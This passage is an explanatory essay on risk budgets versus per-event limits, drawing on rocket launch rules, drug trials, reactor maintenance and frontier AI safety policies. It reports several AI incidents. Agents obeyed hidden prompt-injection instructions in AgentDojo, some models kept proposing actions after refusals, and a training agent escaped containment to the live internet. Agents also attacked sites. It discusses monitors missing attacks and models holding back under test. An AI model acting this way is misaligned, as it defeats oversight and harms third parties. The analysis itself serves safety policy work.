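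Charging each order its 95% figure, or value at risk, also has a flaw. Suppose two orders each have an independent 4% chance of losing $10,000 and otherwise lose nothing. Each has a 95% figure of zero, so the account charges nothing for either. Together they have a 7.8% chance of a loss, so their combined 95% figure is $10,000. This is the same puzzle as the two skiers. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler don't claim that value at risk is the right measure, and note that the average of the worst cases doesn't have this flaw when losses add up.

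### Do real agents act alike?

The simulation assumes that one event can push many agents into the same action. To check this, the researchers studied 38,452 records of AI agents at work in two public tests. In τ-bench, agents handle customer requests for shops and airlines. In AgentDojo, they work with material that contains an attacker's hidden instructions.

For τ-bench, the researchers treated several attempts at the same task as independent agents facing the same situation. The agents' choice of outside action, such as a payment or a deletion, depended far more on the task than on the agent. For AgentDojo, they looked at 35 hidden instructions that agents met while working on different tasks. On average, 84% of the agents that met the same instruction took the same kind of outside action, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%.

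The AgentDojo result is stronger evidence of correlated action, because agents with different jobs had no other reason to act alike. The agreement in τ-bench is partly to be expected, since agents that receive the same refund request ought to issue the refund. Neither test measures money lost, so the records support the assumption that agents act together, but not the assumption that they lose more when they do. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that correlated action is the common case, but that is a lot to infer from tests in which the researchers chose what the agents had in common.

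### Losses with no common unit

The experiment deals with financial losses, which are easy to budget and which the company can usually recover in part. It therefore makes sense to price each order by how much the company could not recover. A draft order that the company can cancel costs almost nothing, while a signed long-term contract costs nearly its full value. With this pricing, the account let through 1.8 times as much business as a cap on the face value of orders. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types of order became more alike.

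Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say that leaked data, interrupted services and damage to a reputation are hard to express in a single unit. They suggest a separate budget for each kind of loss, but did not test this. With separate budgets, a company could not leak more records because it had money left in its financial budget. Someone would still have to decide how many email addresses equal one medical file within the data budget.

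Some harms would also be larger than the whole $250,000 budget. The system always refuses an action if its charge exceeds that amount. That would be the right result for an action that could cause a catastrophe, as long as the charge reflects how bad the outcome could be and not only what happens 95% of the time.

### Pricing each action like an insurer

An insurer also has to price a loss before it happens and hold reserves to cover it. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies this to single actions by AI agents. Each type of action has a fixed safe alternative. Before an agent acts, the system calculates a cautious charge for the extra risk compared with that alternative. If the charge fits within the remaining reserve, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the system uses the alternative or refers the decision to a person.

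Chen sorts actions into seven classes: reading, adding data, changing data, destroying data, small payments, large payments and commitments to outsiders. If an agent tries to delete a database table and the reserve is too low, the system only records the request. It turns a large payment into a draft for a person to approve.

Commitments to outsiders, such as a legal email or an order that binds a supplier, outrank all other classes, even when money is also involved. Chen argues that an insurer can quote a price for losing money, but that undoing an obligation to a third party without their agreement "cannot be priced at any budget". When the reserve can't cover such a commitment, the system hands it to a human operator.

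The scheme also has a true per-event limit. The line between small and large payments doesn't depend on how much reserve is left, so a company with a large reserve can't treat large refunds as small ones.

The reserve needed to let agents carry out half of what they were authorised to do varied by a factor of 22 across four test settings. Three language models then proposed changes to a live database. None caused a loss when the reserve was low, but some were more persistent than others in proposing actions after a refusal. The reserve a company needs therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

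Chen's scheme doesn't charge small payments against the reserve, so that rule alone would let through any number of small refunds. Chen refers to a companion paper for a proof that splitting an action gains nothing as long as one reserve covers all the pieces. Fifty agents with fifty reserves would still have the price alert problem, because each agent's order would fit within its own reserve. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler make this criticism of existing pricing schemes, which protect against splitting by one agent but don't keep a total across agents.

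### Who bears the risk?

Separate risks add up when the same person or company bears all of them. The patient with three conditions bears all three risks, and the purchasing company bears the losses of all 50 agents, so it is right to add those up. The two skiers bear one risk each, so theirs don't add up.

Keeping a separate total for each person who bears the risk also makes a risk budget much less strange when applied to the courts. If jurors had to count every risk they had taken, their past verdicts would change the standard of proof for a stranger. This would not happen if they counted only the risks to the defendant in front of them. Doctors already count this way with doxorubicin, tracking the lifetime total for each patient.

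It also matters whether the people who bear a risk gain anything from it. Every driver exposes pedestrians and other drivers to a small risk, but most people accept this because they use the roads too. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would accept exposing a person to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Such a system is easier to defend before an accident, when everyone faces the same small risk, than afterwards to the family of the person who died.

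When a catastrophe could kill everyone, each person bears the risk of every action, whoever takes it. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's reply therefore gives no reason to judge the actions separately. A step in Tarsney's chain also fails. A thousand people may each be entitled to run a 1% risk if they endanger different victims, but if they all endanger the same group, each member of that group has a 99.996% chance of dying. What one person may do then depends on what others have already done, a conclusion that seemed absurd in the case of juries.

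Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's accounts belong to the company that owns the agents. This works well when the company bears the loss, but if its agents leak customer data, the customers bear it. A customer of ten companies is exposed to ten fleets of agents. Each fleet may be within its own budget, but nobody adds up the risks for that customer. To do so, the companies would have to share an account and charge it before any of their agents acted.

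## How do the rules for rockets, drug trials, reactors and AI models combine the two?

Most regulators of dangerous activities combine aggregate safety budgets with per-event limits. The US rules for rocket launches show most clearly how the two fit together, because all their limits are numbers.

### Rocket launches

Under *Safety criteria* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, an operator may launch a rocket only if the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public is at most 1 in 10,000. The operator adds up the risks from falling debris, toxic gas and blast waves from liftoff until the rocket reaches orbit. This is an aggregate budget of B = 0.0001 expected casualties, so an operator can take more risk with debris if the fuel is less toxic, or fly near a town if the rest of the route crosses the sea.

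Separately, no member of the public may face more than a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty in any one launch. Without this limit, the operator could put the entire budget on one person living near the launch pad, a risk of 1 in 10,000. The limits are higher for people who work at neighbouring launch sites, at 1 in 100,000 each and 2 in 10,000 as a group.

The third limit applies to failures. Any reasonably foreseeable failure must cause at most 0.001 expected casualties, given that it happens. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, explains the calculation in *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024):

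E[C | failure] = E_C(failure) / P(failure)

Here E_C(failure) is the failure's share of the expected casualties for the flight, and P(failure) is its probability.

Suppose a rocket has a one in a million chance of a failure that injures 50 people in a crowd. The expected number of casualties is 50 / 1,000,000 = 0.00005, which is half the budget. If the same 50 people would always be the victims, each faces a risk of exactly one in a million, which is also allowed. But the failure would cause 50 casualties, which is 50,000 times the conditional limit of 0.001.

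The FAA chose a conditional measure so that the result would not depend on the rocket's probability of failure. If the operator revises that probability from one in a million to one in a billion, the expected casualties also fall by a factor of 1,000, so dividing them by the probability still gives 50.

The conditional limit also stops operators from using a rocket's reliability to justify flying closer to people. Suppose every possible failure of a rocket would cause the same expected number of casualties. The two limits are equally strict when the rocket has a 10% chance of failing, because 10% of 0.001 is 0.0001. A rocket with a 1% chance of failing could, under the budget alone, fly a route on which each failure causes 0.01 expected casualties, but the conditional limit allows only 0.001.

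An operator who can't meet the conditional limit can instead rely on flight abort, which usually means destroying the rocket or shutting down its engines before it can reach a populated area. Alternatively, the operator can show that the vehicle has enough "demonstrated reliability" for the FAA to accept the danger.

The FAA also guards against missing a brief danger by averaging over time. Suppose a rocket is equally likely to fail in each of 100 seconds. A failure in one particular second would drop debris on a town, with 0.05 expected casualties, and a failure in any other second would drop it in the sea. The average over all 100 seconds is 0.0005, which is under the limit of 0.001, but the figure for the dangerous second is 50 times the limit. The FAA advises operators to use intervals of one second or less, unless a longer one captures the danger just as well, and to simulate at least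 300 failures of each type per interval.

A failure counts as reasonably foreseeable if a methodical study of the whole system would identify it, however improbable it is. This test avoids the problem with Lee-Stronach's proposal to ignore unlikely possibilities, which lets people ignore a danger by splitting it into pieces that are each unlikely enough to ignore. But the test can't cover a failure that nobody has thought of.

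The conditional figure also determines the standard for the abort system, which is stricter above 0.01 expected casualties per failure than between 0.001 and 0.01. Aborting scatters debris that can itself do harm, so operators must set their abort rules to avoid aborts that would put the public at more risk than letting the rocket fly on.

The launch rules set a budget for each launch, and another of the same size for a re-entry, but they don't cap the total over a year. A site with 100 launches a year, each at the limit, would have 0.01 expected casualties a year. A neighbour who faced the maximum individual risk every time would have an annual casualty risk of about 1 in 10,000. That matches HSE's limit on the annual risk of death for a member of the public, although a launch casualty may survive. The rule is an aggregate budget within a launch and a per-event limit across launches, so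 the total grows with the number of launches.

### Drug trials

Trials of new cancer drugs usually start with a low dose and raise it from one group of patients to the next. Doctors look for the highest dose at which an acceptable share of patients, often between 20% and 33%, have side effects severe enough to require a lower dose or a break from the drug. This limits the rate of serious harm but does not rule it out for any one patient.

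The simplest method is the "3+3" design. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next group gets a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them is affected. If two or more patients are affected, the doctors stop raising the dose. When each patient has a probability p of a severe side effect, the chance that the trial moves up is

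(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

| True share of patients with severe side effects | Chance that the trial moves to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule is a weak test because it rests on three to six people. About one time in six, the doctors would raise a dose that already harms half of the patients. Researchers accept this partly because the patients are already gravely ill and may benefit, and partly because doctors can treat many of the side effects. A low white cell count, for example, usually recovers, as it does with doxorubicin.

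The design counts all severe side effects equally, whether a bad rash or a death. Trial protocols therefore often add a rule that pauses dosing after any death the drug may have caused, whatever the overall rate of severe side effects.

Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from a trial, so it is much harder to justify tolerating some rate of grave harm among them. In January 2016 the research company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial, on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France. Earlier groups had taken up to 20 mg a day for ten days without serious harm. Six people in the next group took 50 mg a day. On the evening of the fifth day, one of them fell ill and went to hospital. Biotrial gave the others their sixth dose the next morning. The first volunteer died a week after falling ill, and some of the others developed brain injuries.

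A limit on the rate of serious illness would not have stopped that sixth dose. One case among six volunteers is 17%, which a cancer trial would tolerate, and the rate among everyone who had taken the drug was far lower. A rule that paused dosing after one grave event would have stopped it. The pause could not have saved the man who died, and nobody knows how much damage five doses had already done to the others, but it would have spared them further exposure while doctors investigated.

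The European Medicines Agency's guidance on early trials, revised in 2017, recommends stopping dosing after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two reactions in the same group that are severe but not classed as serious. It also recommends staggered dosing, in which one volunteer takes a new dose before the rest of the group.

Staggering, like any per-event rule, can limit harm to one event only if the harm appears before the next event begins. In a London trial of the antibody TGN1412 in 2006, six volunteers received the drug within about an hour, and all six became critically ill the same day. A one-day gap after the first volunteer would have limited the harm to one person. In Rennes the illness appeared on the fifth day, so with a one-day gap the second volunteer would already have taken four doses.

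### Reactor maintenance

Operators of nuclear plants often repair safety equipment while the reactor is running, which temporarily leaves the plant with fewer defences. Engineers use the plant's risk model to calculate the core damage frequency with that equipment out of service. Under US industry guidance, this frequency should not normally exceed one in 1,000 per reactor-year, even briefly. The extra probability of core damage accumulated over a single equipment outage should not normally exceed one in 100,000, and the plant takes additional precautions once it passes one in a million.

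The extra probability is

(frequency during the repair − normal frequency) × length of the repair in years

The median normal frequency in Siu and colleagues' survey of US models is one in 20,000 a year. If taking an emergency generator out of service raises a plant's frequency tenfold from that level, to one in 2,000, the plant accumulates about 1.2 millionths of extra probability per day. It then needs additional precautions within the first day and reaches its allowance of one in 100,000 after about eight days.

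Suppose that repairing two pumps at the same time would raise the frequency to one in 500 a year. An hour in this state adds only about 0.2 millionths, so the allowance for the outage would last for about 45 hours. The momentary limit still prohibits the repair, because with both pumps out of service, one more fault could be enough to damage the core. The estimated risk is small only because the engineers expect to finish in an hour, and it depends on the model being right about a combination of missing equipment that operators have rarely seen.

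Some plants may calculate for themselves how long a repair can take, but they generally have to finish within 30 days even if the model would allow more. The limit is useful because it doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the model estimates that going without a piece of equipment raises the frequency of core damage by only one in 100,000 a year, so that the allowance would last a full year. If the true increase is 100 times larger, a year without that equipment adds a probability of core damage of one in 1,000. Stopping at 30 days cuts that to about one in 12,000, which is still eight times the allowance.

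Each outage has its own allowance, so the renewal problem returns. Five outages in a year that each used the full allowance would add a risk of one in 20,000, doubling the median plant's annual risk. Someone therefore also has to track the total over the year.

### What AI developers limit

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework of its kind in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. These frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, lists commitments to halt development if "capabilities of concern" appear before the developer has suitable safeguards.

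OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for each of three dangers: cyber offence, biological and other weapons, and loss of control over a model. It sets no tiers for a fourth danger, harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. In cyber offence, a tier 1 model offers about as much help as public sources or gives technical assistance with known methods of attack. A tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development.

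These thresholds resemble the FAA's conditional limit. They depend on how much damage a model could do if it or someone using it tried, not on how likely that is. More capable models require stricter safeguards, just as abort systems must meet a stricter standard on more dangerous flights. A long record of harmless answers doesn't exempt a model, so the thresholds are per-event limits, with each model as the event.

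The FAA measures severity in casualties, while OpenAI describes it in words. Under its governance framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and it releases the model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", which the framework does not quantify.

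The framework does set a numerical threshold for harm. It covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Fifty separate incidents that each killed ten people would cause 500 deaths, but none would reach the 50-death threshold. Other policies may cover such cases, but this part of the definition has the same gap as the purchasing agents' local limits.

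Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets capability thresholds, such as one for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. Its industry-wide safety standard calls for developers to make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. The policy gives little detail in advance about which tests would settle whether it has, because AI is changing too quickly to specify them.

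One of Anthropic's thresholds is numerical, but it measures the speed of research. The company considers it met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and the automation of research is a plausible cause. If a normal year makes AI training nine times as effective, by tripling both computing power and efficiency, a year at double speed makes it 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

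On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had said its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the first rests on Anthropic's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

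A model can cross such a threshold while the risk of catastrophe remains low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Developers can use a capability threshold to decide when to look more closely and add safeguards, but not to measure how much risk remains afterwards.

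### The argument against a limit of one's own

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. The current version drops that commitment. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic argues that the total risk to society is what matters, and that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace.

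This argument concerns the total risk across companies, and whether it holds depends on the numbers. Suppose Anthropic's models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and four rivals carry 2% each, for a total of 9%. If Anthropic stops and each rival's risk rises to 2.1% because there is less safety research to draw on, the total falls to 8.4% and stopping is right. If each rival's risk rises to 2.5%, the total rises to 10% and stopping makes things worse. The argument therefore needs an estimate of how rivals would respond, which is at least as uncertain as the risk estimates that developers avoid publishing.

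Any of the five companies could make the same argument, including the one with the weakest safeguards. The FAA doesn't face this problem, because every operator needs a licence and a company that cancels a launch doesn't make other rockets more dangerous. Anthropic has also made commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions. GovAI concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments that a company won't follow, but it leaves open whether the change will do more good than harm.

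### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI has paused work on its models twice since the summer, for different reasons. In August it announced a two-week pause in parts of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing development at the "Critical" threshold.

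OpenAI acted on evidence that Astra might have crossed the threshold, which is how a per-event limit should work. This fits its stated practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out.

The September pause began after an AI agent in a training run reached the public internet, although OpenAI had meant to confine it to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

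This incident would have used very little of an aggregate harm budget, since the agent only reached a public chatbot. The pause was still justified because, as Ord and colleagues explain, a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and here one of the premises had turned out to be false. Stopping the other work was also reasonable, because one weakness in the network could affect many runs at once. In Rennes, by contrast, Biotrial kept dosing the rest of the group after the first volunteer's illness had cast doubt on the drug's safety.

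*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to "hit pause" again. The condition is sensible, but OpenAI itself decided when it had been met. Launch operators must also deal with safety anomalies before the next flight, but a regulator can withhold their licence.

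The pauses also don't count toward any cumulative limit. Each incident led to a repair and a restart. An aggregate rule would count the incidents and could, for example, require an outside review after the third containment failure in a year, even if the company had fixed each one. Repeated failures with different causes suggest that the next safety case will also contain a mistake.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a week after the September incident, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

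OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate protections for research, use by staff and public release. Models now train without live internet access, and the company can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is faster than the circuit breaker Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested, but it still depends on a person or monitoring program detecting the problem. In the Rennes trial, the warning came about half a day before the next dose, which left plenty of time to stop it, but nobody gave the order.

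On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No threshold triggered the pause. The company's policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit, as an April update made explicit (Anthropic, 2026). A voluntary pause can come earlier than any rule would require, but the company can also end it at any time.

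Pausing releases protects the public from misuse but does little about dangers inside the company. Anthropic warns in its policy that, in the near term, sabotage by a misaligned AI system is most relevant where AI companies use their own models heavily, because such a system could influence how they train its successors.

### Would a number be false precision?

AI developers could in principle adopt limits like the FAA's. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes borrowing risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and doing most of that work before the final training run. Some researchers suggest that governments or companies should decide how much risk they accept, then derive capability thresholds from that level of risk.

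Suppose a government accepts a one in 1,000 chance a year that an AI model leads to a successful biological attack, and expects ten groups a year to try. By the union bound, the total risk stays within that limit if the model raises each group's chance of success by at most one in 10,000. Testers could ask whether the model's help raises the chance by more than that. Without the annual limit, they can only ask whether the help is "significant", which two testers can easily disagree about.

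The main objection is that these figures would be guesses, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. If the FAA's budget of 0.0001 expected casualties applied to the release of a model that might cause 50 deaths, the chance of that incident would have to be at most two in a million. Showing this by trial would take about 1.5 million releases without such an incident. A published figure of two in a million would be an opinion, but readers might take it for a measurement. A company under commercial pressure could also adjust its assumptions until the result fell below the limit, then treat that result as permission to release the model.

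Those are good reasons not to base the decision on a single number, but weaker reasons to use words instead, because words like "unlikely" also express probabilities and leave each reader to choose a different one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to detect "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these to mean 1% and 70% gets a risk of 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3%. Another who takes them to mean 10% and 55% gets 0.1 × 0.45 = 4.5%, 15 times as high. Other claims in the report, for instance that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, would reduce both figures, but they are also in words.

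A wide range of risk estimates can be enough to make a decision. If experts put a risk anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, and the limit is 0.01%, the system fails even at the lowest estimate. If the limit is 1%, it falls within the range, so the experts know that their disagreement matters and where to look for more evidence.

The FAA's conditional limit doesn't depend on the probability that the rocket fails, and an AI developer could similarly leave out the probability that a model is misaligned, which is the most doubtful number. The developer would instead assume that the model is trying to do harm and measure how much it could do before the safeguards stopped it. Testers can simulate this by instructing a model to attack in a closed environment. If the monitoring misses 4 of 200 staged attacks, its estimated miss rate is 2%, and with 95% confidence the true rate is no more than about 5%.

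But a real attacker may be cleverer than the staged one, and a model that recognises the test may hold back. If an undetected attack could kill 10,000 people, a 2% miss rate means 200 expected deaths per attack, whereas the FAA's limit is 0.001. Better monitoring alone could hardly close that gap, so the developer would also have to restrict what the model can reach, much as a launch operator moves the flight path away from a city.

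### What the other fields have

| Field | Aggregate limit | Per-event limit | Unit of harm | Who can refuse permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launches | 1 in 10,000 expected casualties per launch | 0.001 expected casualties if a foreseeable failure happens, unless the operator uses flight abort or proves reliability | A death or serious injury | The FAA |
| Early drug trials | For cancer drugs, often 20% to 33% of patients with severe side effects | Pause after a single grave event | A side effect, graded by severity | Medicines regulators and ethics committees |
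| Reactor maintenance | 1 in 100,000 extra probability of core damage per outage | Core damage frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year at any moment | Damage to the reactor core | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Advanced AI models | No agreed figure | Capability thresholds, and pauses after incidents | No agreed unit | Mostly the developer |

Rockets break up, reactor pumps seize and patients in drug trials fall ill often enough for engineers and doctors to check at least part of their calculations against real failures. Launch rules require an operator's method to give results that match those from past mishaps and tests, or are more cautious. AI developers have no catastrophes to count, but they do have a growing number of smaller incidents. If developers reported these in a common form, the data could serve the same purpose as pump failure data in reactor models, though it would provide little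 information about dangers that arise only in more capable models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is partly an attempt to collect such evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the law's approach. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies get powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

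Checking a company's claims is far from licensing its models. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Outside reviewers such as METR work by agreement with the companies. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, although METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether this affected the findings. Launch operators can't negotiate limits on what the FAA publishes about their rockets in exchange for access.

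The lack of an agreed unit may be the easiest gap to close. OpenAI's governance framework covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A risk that is negligible by the second definition could be serious by the first. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, says AI has "no common measuring stick" and calls for official hazard levels modelled on those for nuclear facilities, each with required safeguards. It also proposes independent examiners inside the companies. Hazard levels would make developers' thresholds comparable, but each threshold would still apply to a single model, without capping the total risk.

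A cap on the total would also need an agreed period or event to apply to. Launches, doses and outages begin and end, so a regulator can give each one an allowance and check afterwards whether the operator kept to it, but a model may answer millions of people a day for years. If the allowance applies to each release, a company can take more total risk by releasing more models. If it applies to each year, someone has to decide how much of the allowance an older model still uses. And if thieves copy a model, its risk continues after the company has withdrawn it, and the company can't get the copy back by taking less risk later.
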